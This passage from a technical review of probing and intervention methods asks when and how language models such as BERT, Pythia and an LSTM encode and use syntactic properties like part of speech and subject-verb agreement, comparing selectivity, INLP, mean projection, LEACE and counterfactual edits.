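Conditional probing measures only the information that the hidden state *h* adds to the word itself. Subtracting a word-only baseline had suggested that part-of-speech information decays in the later layers of RoBERTa. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word decays, while the rest persists into deeper layers. Over a training run, the same method would keep a layer's loss of word identity from being mistaken for a loss of syntax.

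### Selectivity curves for Pythia

Wang and colleagues computed selectivity through most of pretraining for two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They used 19 checkpoints, from step 1 to step 143,000, and fitted linear probes to every layer, with three random seeds for the real task and three for the control. Four of their 12 tasks are syntactic:

- part of speech, with 16 tags
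- the relation between a word and its head, with 30 labels
- the distance and direction to the head, in 9 bins
- the word's depth in the dependency tree, in 12 classes

Three more tasks concern meaning, such as whether a name refers to a person, an organisation or a place. In the other five, the probe predicts how frequent a word is or how strongly it is associated with the words just before it.

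Control scores changed very little during training. For part of speech and several other tasks, the selectivity curve is therefore close to the raw curve shifted up or down, so both rise by similar amounts. The invented example above, where control accuracy drops by a tenth in one interval, is not typical of these models. But the published curves are medians over layers, so opposite changes in individual layers could cancel out.

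Wang and colleagues compared each onset of decodability with the first peak of Concept Energy, which measures how strongly the gradients of the model's loss concentrate on the probe's directions. Using raw scores instead of selectivity changed the order of the two events for only one task out of 12 in each model, although onsets could still have moved without changing that order.

In both models, selectivity was below zero at every checkpoint for two syntactic tasks, distance to the head and depth in the tree. Both properties depend more on the sentence than on the word, so a linear probe learns an arbitrary label for each word more easily than the real one. If "decodable" meant selectivity above zero, neither property would ever become decodable in these models. Yet selectivity rose steadily on both tasks, so the steepest-rise rule still assigns them an onset. Wang and colleagues advise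 caution in interpreting such cases. Negative selectivity does not show that the information is absent, and for these two tasks a comparison with the untrained model or with the words alone would be easier to interpret.

On the five word-statistics tasks, by contrast, selectivity is higher than the real score, and on some it exceeds 1. These tasks are scored by *R*², which is negative when predictions are worse than always giving the average. Their test items, whether single words or short sequences, never occur in the training set, so memorising training items doesn't help and the control score is negative. Subtracting this negative score from the real score raises selectivity. Selectivity can therefore be compared between checkpoints on one task, but not between tasks built in different ways.

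### How much of an agreement score is left for syntax?

Wang and colleagues also trained a probe for subject-verb agreement on Pythia-410M. The probe predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural from the hidden state at the last token before it. The sentences come from the Wikipedia collection of Linzen and colleagues, and each has one to four attractors. Removing sentences whose verb was "is" or "are" left 29,985, and Wang and colleagues used 5,998 of these as the test set. No prefix occurs in both the training and test sets.

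Always answering "plural" gives an accuracy of 0.669. A look-up rule that uses only the last word of the prefix gets 0.847. It gives the answer that most often followed that word in the training set, or "plural" if the word is new.

That is surprisingly high for sentences with attractors, where the last noun is supposed to mislead. It is probably because choosing only such sentences creates a new shortcut. If the last word is an attractor, its number is the opposite of the subject's, so "cabinet" predicts a plural verb and "cabinets" a singular one. A probe can learn this reversed rule from its training labels. The language model can't rely on it, because in ordinary text the nearest noun usually agrees with the verb.

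The probe reached about 0.93 after roughly 1,000 steps. That is 26 points above the majority class, but the last word alone accounts for 18 of them. Only the remaining 8 points, about 500 of the 5,998 test sentences, require anything beyond the look-up rule.

Even those 8 points may not all come from syntax. The look-up rule has to guess when the last word never occurred in training, whereas a probe can generalise from similar words. The probe might also use the first noun of the sentence, which requires no phrase structure. But syntax could contribute more than 8 points if the probe sometimes relies on the subject in sentences where the last word would give the same answer. The baseline measures how much of the score the last word could explain, so it can't establish how the probe reached its answers.

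The words-only baseline of 0.847 also matters for dating the rise. A curve that climbs from 0.67 to 0.93 can rise fastest while it is still below that baseline, where the last word could explain the whole score. Wang and colleagues place the steepest rise in selectivity near step 297, but that date alone doesn't show that the probe had passed 0.847 by then. The step at which the probe first clearly exceeds 0.847 would be a safer estimate of when information from the rest of the sentence becomes decodable.

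### Should a probe be weak?

Control tasks favour probes that are bad at memorising, and Pimentel and colleagues object to this. They see probing as an attempt to measure mutual information, which is how much knowing the hidden state *R* reduces uncertainty about the label *T*. A probe *q* can only give a lower bound on it:

I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*) ≥ H(*T*) − H*q*(*T* | *R*)

H(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the hidden state, H(*T* | *R*) is the true uncertainty after seeing it, and H*q*(*T* | *R*) is the probe's average loss. A more accurate probe has a lower loss, which brings the bound closer to the true value, so a researcher should always use the best probe available. Pimentel and colleagues therefore call the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" a false dichotomy.

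They also criticise the control tasks themselves. Giving "love" a single label in every context removes the ambiguity that makes tagging a linguistic task. The ideal solution to a control task is a look-up table with no learned parameters, which has little in common with language. Memorising is also part of knowing a language, since speakers have to learn words one by one.

Pimentel and colleagues point out that if a network turns every sentence into a different set of vectors, its hidden states contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would therefore reveal facts about the language and none about the model. The same is true of a network with random weights, provided that it also keeps sentences distinct. With perfect probes, the trajectory would be flat from step 0, with no onset to find. Pimentel and colleagues suggest that researchers instead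 study how easily information can be extracted, though they consider this hard to define.

Hewitt and colleagues reply that probing should measure usable information, meaning the information that a specified family of functions can extract, rather than mutual information. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version, but someone without the key can use only the readable one. Choosing linear probes is then a hypothesis about how the model encodes the property. Training can increase the usable information in a hidden state, which a rising curve would reflect.

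That leaves open how to choose the probe family. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, agree that a representation can't be judged by probe accuracy alone, but they show that restricting probes to the simplest ones doesn't solve the problem. With the simplest probes, vectors that only identify each word score higher than BERT's, because such probes can exploit little beyond word identity. They propose reporting the best accuracy at each level of probe complexity and using harder tasks, such as parsing whole sentences.

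Voita and Titov combine accuracy and effort in one number, the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. In one version, the sender transmits a small batch of labels, both sides train the same probe on it, and the probe's predictions shorten the code for the next batch. Labels that a probe can learn from few examples take fewer bits. On ELMo's word vectors, a neural probe with two hidden layers scored 96.3% on control tags and 93.7% on real ones, so its selectivity was negative. But the control tags took 302,000 bits and the real ones 173,000, so the real tags were much easier to learn.

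Another criticism is that control accuracy may not depend only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this doubt after a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on control tags. Hewitt and Liang's own figures support it, since the same linear probe scored 75.7% on the untrained layer, 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second. Control accuracy therefore depends on the hidden states as well as the probe, so it has to be measured again at each checkpoint.

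*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent controls for selecting a probe. They serve different purposes in a trajectory, because an untrained model gives a single fixed baseline, while accuracy on the control task can change throughout training.

A weak probe is easier to justify for dating when information becomes available, because a sufficiently powerful probe could decode the property at step 0.

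### Selectivity and use

Better controls strengthen only the claim that a property is decodable. Researchers compute selectivity from hidden states, two sets of labels and two probes, without using the model's later layers or readout and without changing anything in the running model. They can also use control labels in interventions, where they compare effects on the output.

The two-dimensional example from the previous section shows that a probe can have high selectivity for information the model does not use. A probe for number is always right, whatever the angle of the readout's direction. A control probe is close to chance because all plural subjects produce the same state, which does not identify the word. Selectivity is therefore about 0.5, the highest value one can expect with two equally common labels. It is the same at every angle, including 0°, where the model does not use number.

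## What does erasing a syntactic property reveal?

If a model uses a property, deleting that property from its hidden states should make its predictions worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Amnesic Probing*. They remove everything that a linear probe can use to recover the property from a running model's hidden states, let the model continue from the altered states, and measure how well it still predicts words. Unlike selectivity, the result depends on the model's own later computation.

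### Removing a property by repeated projection

The removal method is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out* (2020). For a property with two labels, such as singular and plural, a linear probe finds one direction *w*. Subtracting each hidden state's component along that direction gives

*h*′ = *h* − *w* (*w* · *h*) / (*w* · *w*)

Now *w* · *h*′ is zero for every state, so the probe gives the same answer each time. With more labels, the probe has a matrix *W* with one row per label, and the projection removes all the rows at once:

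*h*′ = (*I* − *W*⁺*W*) *h*

Here *I* is the identity matrix and *W*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *W*. The result *h*′ lies in the nullspace of *W*, so *Wh*′ = 0.

One projection is usually not enough, because a new probe can often recover the property from what remains. INLP therefore repeatedly fits a new probe to the projected states and projects out its directions. Elazar and colleagues stop when the latest probe scores within one point of always guessing the most common label.

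### Two controls

Removing almost anything from a hidden state can worsen a model's performance. Elazar and colleagues therefore also remove random directions, as many as they removed to erase the property. If this worsens performance as much as erasing the property does, they conclude there is no evidence that the model uses the property.

The other control restores the erased property. They attach a vector for the correct label to each erased state and retrain the output layer to use it. If accuracy recovers, losing the label is enough to explain the earlier drop. They call this control "selectivity", but it is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name.

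Restoration is a lenient test because the correct label can give the model information it didn't have before. For example, a model predicts a hidden word more accurately when given the label "determiner." Accuracy can therefore exceed its original level even if the erasure also removed other information.

### Results for BERT

Elazar and colleagues tested six properties in BERT: 12 coarse part-of-speech tags, 45 fine ones, 41 dependency relations, 19 named-entity labels, whether a phrase starts at a given word, and whether one ends there. They ran the test with the target word visible to BERT and with it masked, as in pretraining. With the word visible, BERT predicted it correctly 94% of the time before erasure. The table gives the masked results for erasure from the last hidden state. Masked accuracy before erasure was 57.0% for the first three properties and 57.7% for the others, which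 were tested on a different corpus.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | After random removal | After restoring the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 84.4% (31.8%) | 240 | 33.3% | 54.6% | 66.5% |
| Fine part of speech | 78.3% (13.2%) | 675 | 6.0% | 24.7% | 59.5% |
| Dependency relation | 71.2% (11.4%) | 820 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 20.5% |
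| Named entity | 90.7% (86.1%) | 95 | 48.4% | 56.9% | 60.4% |
| Phrase start | 85.5% (59.3%) | 35 | 56.9% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| Phrase end | 83.2% (58.5%) | 52 | 56.2% | 57.3% | 60.8% |

Erasing coarse part-of-speech information lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by almost 24 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by about two. The drop was concentrated in function words. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In one example sentence, BERT's prediction changed from "and" to "rotate".

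Phrase boundaries are about as easy to decode as coarse parts of speech, yet erasing them lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points for starts and 1.5 for ends. With the word visible, accuracy rose slightly. As Elazar and colleagues suggest, BERT may stop using phrase boundaries before its last layer. In the masked condition, erasing them lowered accuracy most in layers 5 to 7, although the drop was still small for phrase starts.

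Removing dependency relations causes the largest drop in the table, leaving BERT with 4.7% accuracy, but this result is the least informative. Removing 820 random directions leaves the same accuracy, and restoring the labels recovers only a fraction of the loss, so this run can't show whether BERT uses dependency relations. With the word visible, removing dependency relations does somewhat more damage, leaving 7.1% accuracy compared with 12.3% after random removal.

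In the visible condition, the rank correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the damage from erasing it was only about 0.09. This is weak evidence, because a sample of six properties can reveal only a very strong correlation. The damage is also hard to compare across properties, because erasing a property with more labels usually removes more directions.

*Probing via Prompting* reports a similar mismatch in GPT-2, a next-token predictor, using a cruder kind of removal. The model has 144 attention heads, which move information between token positions. For each of five properties, the paper deleted the 96 heads most important to that property. Deleting 96 random heads raised the loss from 3.42 to 6.94, and deleting the 96 most important to part of speech raised it to 7.21, so most of the damage had little to do with that property.

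### Why repeated projection damages other information

A two-dimensional example shows how INLP can delete information it was not meant to remove. Let a hidden state be (*n*, *m*), where *n* is the number of the subject and *m* is the number of the last noun before the verb, with +1 for plural and −1 for singular. All four combinations are equally common. Suppose a probe for the subject's number learns the direction (2, 1). It is always right because 2*n* + *m* has the same sign as *n*.

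Projecting out (2, 1) leaves one dimension, in which each state's position is proportional to 2*m* − *n*. Plural subjects are at 1 and −3, and singular ones are at 3 and −1. A new probe can still classify three of the four states correctly, so INLP continues. The next projection removes the remaining dimension, which also erases the number of the last noun.

Projecting out the difference between the average plural and singular states avoids this problem. The average is (1, 0) for plural subjects and (−1, 0) for singular ones, so the projection removes *n* and leaves *m* untouched. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) propose this method, which they call mean projection, in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. They explain that the direction found by an INLP classifier depends mostly on the states closest to the boundary between the labels, so one projection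 can leave the two groups well separated.

When they removed gender from word vectors, one mean projection was enough to stop linear classifiers from recovering it, whereas INLP needed 10 to 15 rounds. INLP did better on some measures of the remaining space, but adding random projections after the mean projection produced the same improvements. So the later rounds of INLP seem to act largely like random projections.

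### LEACE and equal averages

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved when linear erasure is complete. No linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if, and only if, the average hidden state is the same for every label. For grammatical number, the condition is

E[*h* | singular] = E[*h* | plural]

Equivalently, no coordinate of the hidden state may be correlated with the label. Many transformations meet this condition, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that moves the hidden states least, measured by average squared distance. In general, it rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction, finds the part correlated with the labels, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. With two labels, this reduces to

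*h*′ = *h* − *d* · [*d*ᵀΣ⁻¹(*h* − *h̄*)] / [*d*ᵀΣ⁻¹*d*]

Here *d* is the difference between the two averages, *h̄* is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how their coordinates vary together. The term *d*ᵀΣ⁻¹(*h* − *h̄*) is proportional to the best linear prediction of the label. LEACE therefore moves each state along *d* in proportion to how strongly it predicts "plural". Mean projection also moves states along *d*, but it sets the distance without using Σ.

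Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with the words visible, erasing 18 tags from one layer at a time. LEACE reduced the rank of the hidden states (the number of independent dimensions they span) by 17. Twenty rounds of INLP reduced it by 360 and still left the tags partly recoverable.

The two methods also differed in which layers mattered most. INLP did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE had only mild effects up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11, although linear probes for part of speech do best in earlier layers. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect for visible words at layer 11 when they compared INLP with random removal. A researcher who erases only at the layer where the probe does best could therefore miss most of the effect.

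This pattern may arise partly because later layers can rebuild an erased property. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, the performance of probes on later layers fell by only 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points when they removed it from higher layers. Linear erasure leaves nonlinear traces, which later layers may convert back into a linear code. In the original INLP experiments on gender, the accuracy of linear classifiers fell from 100% to 49% after erasure, but a small neural network still reached 85%.

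To prevent this kind of recovery, Belrose and colleagues erase the property at every layer in turn, fitting each eraser to states that the earlier erasures have changed. They call this concept scrubbing. Scrubbing part of speech from the fully trained Pythia-12B raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20 bits per byte, while erasing random directions raised it only to 0.63.

But that effect is suspiciously large. A predictor that uses only token frequencies scores 2.66 on the same text. Missing information can't explain why the scrubbed model does worse than that, because a model with no information about context could still predict from frequencies. Scrubbing probably disrupted other computations too. Two of the other three Pythia models also ended up worse than the frequency baseline. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on properties much narrower than part of speech, and subject number is one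 such property.

### The BERT results with better erasers

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reran the full procedure, including both controls, on three of the six properties. The table gives BERT's accuracy on masked words after erasure, compared with 57.0% before. The figure in brackets is the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

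| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 33.3% (54.3%) | 48.6% (56.9%) | 50.4% (56.7%) |
| Fine part of speech | 13.9% (4.7%) | 34.2% (56.7%) | 37.6% (56.6%) |
| Dependency relation | 17.0% (9.2%) | 44.6% (56.7%) | 48.2% (56.5%) |

For fine parts of speech and dependency relations, INLP did less damage than random removal, so it provides no evidence that the model uses these properties. Mean projection and LEACE did more damage than random removal on all three properties, so they provide the evidence on dependency relations that the original masked experiment could not.

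The newer methods also make the effects much smaller. The drop from erasing coarse parts of speech shrinks from 24 points with INLP to under 7 with LEACE, so the method seems to have caused most of the original drop. With the words visible, restoring the labels brought accuracy to about 97% after either newer method, but only to 87% after INLP had removed dependency relations.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not retest phrase boundaries because the original data were unavailable. The earlier result is still fairly convincing for the last layer, because INLP's effect on word prediction was close to zero even though INLP tends to delete too much.

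### Correlated features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue against using a probe to decide what to delete in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They prove that a probe can rely on other features even when the property's own features would give perfect accuracy. This happens when the other features also predict the label for the states closest to the decision boundary. Projecting out such a probe's direction can mix the property with other information, and in the worst case it deletes the other information and leaves the property in place.

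To test this, they trained classifiers that could not have learned to use a property, because it never varied in their training data. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the property to erase was the presence of negation words like "nobody" or "never". Repeated projection eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing when negation and contradiction were correlated in the data given to INLP, but not when they were uncorrelated. In the correlated case, a researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on negation. Comparing the result with the effect of removing random directions wouldn't necessarily expose the mistake, because the directions INLP deleted do matter for the task.

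Stopping INLP early doesn't solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues used an artificial task in which a classifier had to detect number words such as "fifteen", and the property to erase was sentence length. At one level of correlation between the two, they stopped INLP as soon as the classifier's accuracy fell. By then, changing a sentence's length changed the predicted probability by about 25%, although the original classifier had not used length.

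LEACE addresses two parts of this objection. It removes all linearly decodable information about the property from the data used to fit it, and it does so without deleting dozens of unnecessary dimensions. But it can still alter features correlated with the property, because it makes every coordinate uncorrelated with the label.

Return to the state (*n*, *m*), but let the last noun have the same number as the subject in 75% of sentences. The averages are now (1, 0.5) for plural subjects and (−1, −0.5) for singular ones, and LEACE turns each state into

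(0, *m* − *n*/2)

A model that uses only the last noun receives +1 or −1 from the second coordinate before erasure. After erasure, the magnitude of this value is 0.5 when the two nouns agree and 1.5 when they differ. Erasure therefore changes the model's probabilities even though the model never used the subject's number. Fitting LEACE to sentences in which the two nouns agree exactly half the time removes this problem for the last noun, but not for correlated features the researcher has not balanced.

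Erasure may also produce states unlike any that ordinary text produces. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, point out that no English noun lacks grammatical number. They masked the verb, erased the subject's number from BERT's last-layer state at the masked position, and tested for remaining number information with separate probes trained on intact states. If removal were complete, these probes should give singular and plural equal probability. On a scale from 0 (no removal) to 1 (complete removal), INLP reached only 0.33 at its best overall setting.

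They attribute this mainly to the idea of a state without grammatical number, rather than to INLP itself. They did not test LEACE, whose guarantee covers probes fitted after erasure but not probes trained on intact states. BERT's later layers were also trained on intact states, so they may respond unpredictably when number is erased.

### Erasure at successive checkpoints

To find when a model starts using grammatical number, a researcher would need to fit a new eraser at every checkpoint and layer. The subspaces that probes identify keep rotating during training, so an eraser fitted to the final model could miss the property at step 1,000. LEACE makes this practical because it needs only averages and covariances, which can be updated as text passes through the model. Each checkpoint also needs its own random-direction control and a fresh probe to check that the erasure worked.

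Word-prediction accuracy is a poor measure here, partly because few words in a text are verbs that show agreement. The relative probability of "is" and "are" after a prefix is more direct. Whether the model picks the right verb is too coarse early in training, as the earlier example with states (*x*, *y*) shows. There, *y* is the subject's number, *x* is a fixed preference for "is", and the angle *a* determines how strongly *y* affects the choice. Erasing number sets *y* to zero:

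| Angle *a* | Score for "are" after plural, before → after erasure | After singular, before → after erasure | Correct verbs, before → after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −0.40 → −0.40 | −0.40 → −0.40 | 50% → 50% |
| 10° | −0.22 → −0.39 | −0.57 → −0.39 | 50% → 50% |
| 30° | 0.15 → −0.35 | −0.85 → −0.35 | 100% → 50% |

At 10°, the model uses grammatical number, but erasing it doesn't change which verb the model prefers. It does raise the average loss on the two verbs from 0.63 to 0.71. If accuracy is already at chance, it can barely fall, so defining onset by lost accuracy would place it too late.

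With a measure based on probabilities, the possible results at one checkpoint read as follows:

| Property before erasure | Effect on the verb's probability | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Not decodable | Not applicable | There is nothing linear to erase, but the model may use a nonlinear code |
| Decodable | Small, and no larger than for random directions | No evidence of use at this layer; the model may have another copy or may have used the property earlier |
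| Decodable | Large for both the property and random directions | The intervention did too much damage to tell |
| Decodable | Larger than for random directions | The model uses the property or something correlated with it |

If grammatical number becomes decodable at step 500 but erasing it has no effect until step 1,000, the model may start using number only after it becomes decodable, or a second copy that the erasure missed may have masked the effect at first. Effect sizes are also hard to compare across checkpoints because the model's overall confidence changes during training.

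A literature search found no study that erased a syntactic property at successive checkpoints of a pretrained language model. In related work, *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) measured how much learned features affect a model's output at three points in pretraining. Between the first two, it found a shift from features for particular tokens to more abstract detectors of grammatical roles. However, these features come from an automatic decomposition of the hidden states, so their effect on the output does not directly measure the model's reliance on a labelled property such as grammatical number.

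The closest study is *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2025). They trained a small transformer for 500 epochs (passes through the data) to translate artificial English sentences into Japanese. In the training data, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects. They then tested the model on sentences where such phrases modified indirect objects, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat". The whole model translated 47% of these sentences correctly, while a subnetwork obtained by switching off some of its weights translated 91% correctly.

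Kumon and Yanaka used concept scrubbing to remove information about phrase boundaries or dependency relations at different points in training. After about epoch 200, the subnetwork's accuracy stayed mostly flat with a syntactic feature removed but kept improving without the removal, so the gap between the two widened. They conclude that the subnetwork learned early on a solution that does not depend on these features, and only gradually added one that does.

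Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about pretraining. Kumon and Yanaka chose the subnetwork's weights by training on examples of the new pattern, so it was not simply a snapshot of the model. They also counted a translation as correct only if every token matched, so a small disturbance could make the whole translation wrong. To check for general damage to word information, they tested word-by-word translation, which needs no syntax. Removing phrase boundaries lowered the subnetwork's score from 87.9% to 83.8%, and removing dependency relations did not lower it. Such damage therefore seems to explain little of the effect, at least in the fully trained model, where they made this check.

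## What does changing a syntactic property reveal?

If a model uses the subject's number, erasing it from a hidden state should make the model worse at choosing the verb, but so would many other kinds of damage. A counterfactual intervention tests a more specific prediction by switching the number to its other value. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that uses number should then move from "are" towards "is", as if the text had begun with "The key". Random damage would not be expected to push the verb consistently towards the opposite form.

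The two-dimensional example from the earlier sections shows the difference. Erasure sets *y*, the subject's number, to zero, whereas a flip reverses its sign. At an angle of 30°, where the model chooses both verbs correctly, the score for "are" changes as follows:

| Subject | Before | After erasure | After a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | 0.15 | −0.35 | −0.85 |
| Singular | −0.85 | −0.35 | 0.15 |

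Flipping the property makes both verbs wrong, whereas erasing it leaves one right, and flipping moves the score twice as far. An ordinary sentence could also produce the flipped state, which avoids Canby and colleagues' objection to erasure that no English noun lacks grammatical number.

### Correcting an LSTM at the subject

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, used probes to correct a language model partway through a sentence. The model was an LSTM with two layers of 650 units. They trained the probes to predict the verb's number from the LSTM's hidden state and memory cell, which carry information from word to word. In sentences where the LSTM went on to choose the wrong verb, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any attractor appeared, so the LSTM seemed to have stored the number badly from the start.

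The team therefore paused the LSTM after the subject and applied four probes, one to the hidden state and one to the memory cell of each layer. They changed each state slightly, in the direction that reduced the probe's error:

*h*′ = *h* − 0.5 ∇*L*(probe(*h*), correct number)

Here *L* is the probe's error and ∇*L* is its gradient with respect to the state. The LSTM then processed the remaining words without further intervention.

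The test set had 41 natural sentences with at least three words between subject and verb, plus nine nonsense versions of each, made by replacing words with random ones of the same grammatical type. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the natural sentences, a gain of only three sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense ones, a gain of about 18 out of 369. The nonsense sentences are also better evidence because familiar word combinations can't help the model.

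In one example, "An official estimate issued in 2003", the LSTM at first scored "suggest" slightly higher than "suggests" (−5.70 against −5.75). After the correction, the score for "suggest" fell to −6.44 and the score for "suggests" rose to −5.69. The scores of the words in between changed by less than 0.03, so the correction was fairly specific.

This improvement is good evidence that the LSTM uses the information the probes decode, since arbitrary damage rarely makes a model more accurate. However, Giulianelli and colleagues pushed the states only towards the correct grammatical number. Pushing them towards the wrong one would have tested whether the model's choice of verb form follows the encoded number in both directions.

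### Where BERT uses number

The LSTM experiment altered the model's state just after it had processed the subject. In a transformer, an intervention can target any position in any layer, and the result can depend on which is chosen. Lasri and colleagues tested different positions and layers in BERT, using repeated projection (INLP) to erase grammatical number rather than flip it. They masked the verb and measured how many percentage points of agreement accuracy BERT lost. Layer 0 refers to the input vectors.

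| Layer | Number erased at the subject | Number erased at the masked verb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 4 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Removing equally many random directions caused a drop of at most 6 points at layer 0 and at most 1 point elsewhere. BERT therefore relies on grammatical number at the subject in early layers and at the verb in late ones. In the last four layers, number is still decodable at the subject, but erasing it there has no effect.

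At layer 8, erasing grammatical number at either position barely matters, although it is decodable at both. Other words probably carry it there. When Lasri and colleagues blocked the verb's attention to the subject over a range of layers, accuracy fell by only about 10 points. Blocking every word's attention to the subject lowered it by up to 40 points. Much of the information therefore reaches the verb through intermediate words, and an experiment that changes one position can miss number information that the model uses elsewhere.

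The effect of changing a property depends on which direction is used as well as where it is applied. Directions learned from nouns had almost no effect at the masked verb, and directions learned from verbs had almost no effect at the noun. A researcher who fits a probe at the subject and flips its direction at the verb would probably see little effect, even in a model that relies on grammatical number.

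### Moving a verb into a relative clause

Flipping grammatical number doesn't by itself show that a model uses syntax, because a model that copies the number of the nearest noun also uses grammatical number. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) instead changed a structural property, whether a word is encoded as being inside a relative clause. In "The skater that the officers love is happy", the verb "is" lies outside the relative clause "that the officers love" and agrees with "skater". If BERT uses clause boundaries, making the masked verb's state encode a position inside the clause should make the predicted verb agree with "officers".

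Their method, AlterRep, extends INLP. The team first fitted eight probes, with directions *w*₁ to *w*₈ at right angles to one another, to separate words inside relative clauses from words outside. Any state *h* then splits into eight components along these directions and a remainder *h*ₙ. AlterRep leaves the remainder alone and gives every component the sign that means "inside":

*h*⁺ = *h*ₙ + α Σ |*w*ᵢ · *h*| *w*ᵢ

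The opposite state, *h*⁻, has a minus sign before α and encodes "outside". With α = 1, a component with the wrong sign changes sign but keeps its magnitude. The team used α = 4, which exaggerates the property, and found similar trends with other values of α.

The probes were fitted only to past-tense sentences, where verbs such as "liked" have the same form for singular and plural subjects. The eight directions are therefore unlikely to encode agreement, so a change in the verb's number should come from the change in structure.

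The error was the wrong verb's share of the probability given to "is" and "are", and it averaged 8% in BERT-base before the intervention. When the two nouns differed in number, encoding "inside" raised the error by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7. Encoding "outside" lowered it by at most 2 points, within the margin of error, but BERT was already nearly always right. Among sentences that BERT had got wrong, encoding "outside" lowered the error by up to 16 points.

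Several controls support the result. The intervention had no significant effect when both nouns had the same number or when the sentence had no relative clause. Intervening on ten random subspaces caused only small changes, which did not follow the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on the other four, though less well, so BERT seems to encode the five types in partly the same way.

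Probes decoded clause membership accurately in every layer, but the intervention had the expected effect only in layers 5 to 8. Lasri and colleagues found that grammatical number at the verb matters only from layer 9 onwards. This order would make sense if BERT uses clause structure to select which noun's number reaches the verb, but neither study tested that sequence directly.

The effect is also incomplete. Even at layer 7, with the property exaggerated fourfold, BERT still gave the correct verb most of the probability on average. BERT may combine clause boundaries with other cues, or the eight directions may have captured only part of the encoding. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that a negative result is harder to interpret than a positive one, because later layers are nonlinear and may transform the altered state in unexpected ways.

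### Exchanging one parse for another

Some sentences have two valid structures, so an intervention can select one. *What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) used sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog [MASK] falling". If "the dog" begins a new clause, the masked verb should be "was". If the woman saw both the boy and the dog falling, it should be "were".

They fitted two kinds of structural probe to a large BERT model. A distance probe predicts how many links separate two words in the dependency tree, and a depth probe predicts how far each word is from the root. To impose a structure, they kept the probe fixed and adjusted the hidden states by gradient descent until the probe's output was as close as possible to the desired tree. BERT's remaining layers then processed the new states.

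Both trees require changes to the same sentence, so general disturbance should not systematically favour "were" under one tree and "was" under the other. With the best distance probe, a three-layer neural network, the plural tree raised the probability of plural verbs significantly more than the singular tree did in layers 4 to 21 of the model. A second set of sentences gave similar results. After "When the dog scratched the vet", one tree favoured adverbs such as "suddenly" and the other favoured pronouns such as "she".

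The depth probe decoded depth well but produced no consistent change. None of the probes consistently affected a BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions. One test sentence began "The smart women and rich men who were desperate", and the model had to identify who was desperate. The answer should depend on whether the clause describes both groups or only the men, but the choice of layer affected the answer more than the choice of tree. Tucker and colleagues suggested that this model may not use the syntax their probes decoded, but acknowledged that they had not proved it.

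### Redundant encoding and dropout probes

The probes may have caused that negative result. A hidden state can contain the same information more than once, and a probe may learn to use a different copy than the model does.

Suppose a model's state is (*n*, *n*), where *n* is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and only the first coordinate determines the verb. A probe that uses only the second coordinate is always correct. Editing a plural state until this probe classifies it as singular changes (1, 1) to (1, −1), and the model still produces "are". A researcher would wrongly conclude that the model does not use number. Editing with a probe that weights both coordinates equally would instead give (−1, −1), and the verb would change to "is".

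*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) looked for such redundancy in BERT's fourth layer. They split each 768-dimensional state in half and estimated how much information each half contained about the word's depth in the tree. The halves had 2.2 and 2.6 nats, a unit of information, while the whole state had only 2.7. If the halves had encoded separate information, the total would have been about 4.8. Redundancy was even greater in the question-answering model, where the halves had 2.7 and 2.8 nats and the whole had 2.8.

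To fix this, they put a dropout layer in front of the probe. In each batch of the probe's training, dropout sets a new random selection of the state's coordinates to zero. A probe that relies on a single copy of the syntactic information fails whenever dropout removes that copy, so the probe learns to spread its weights over all the copies. Gradient descent on the state then changes all the copies too.

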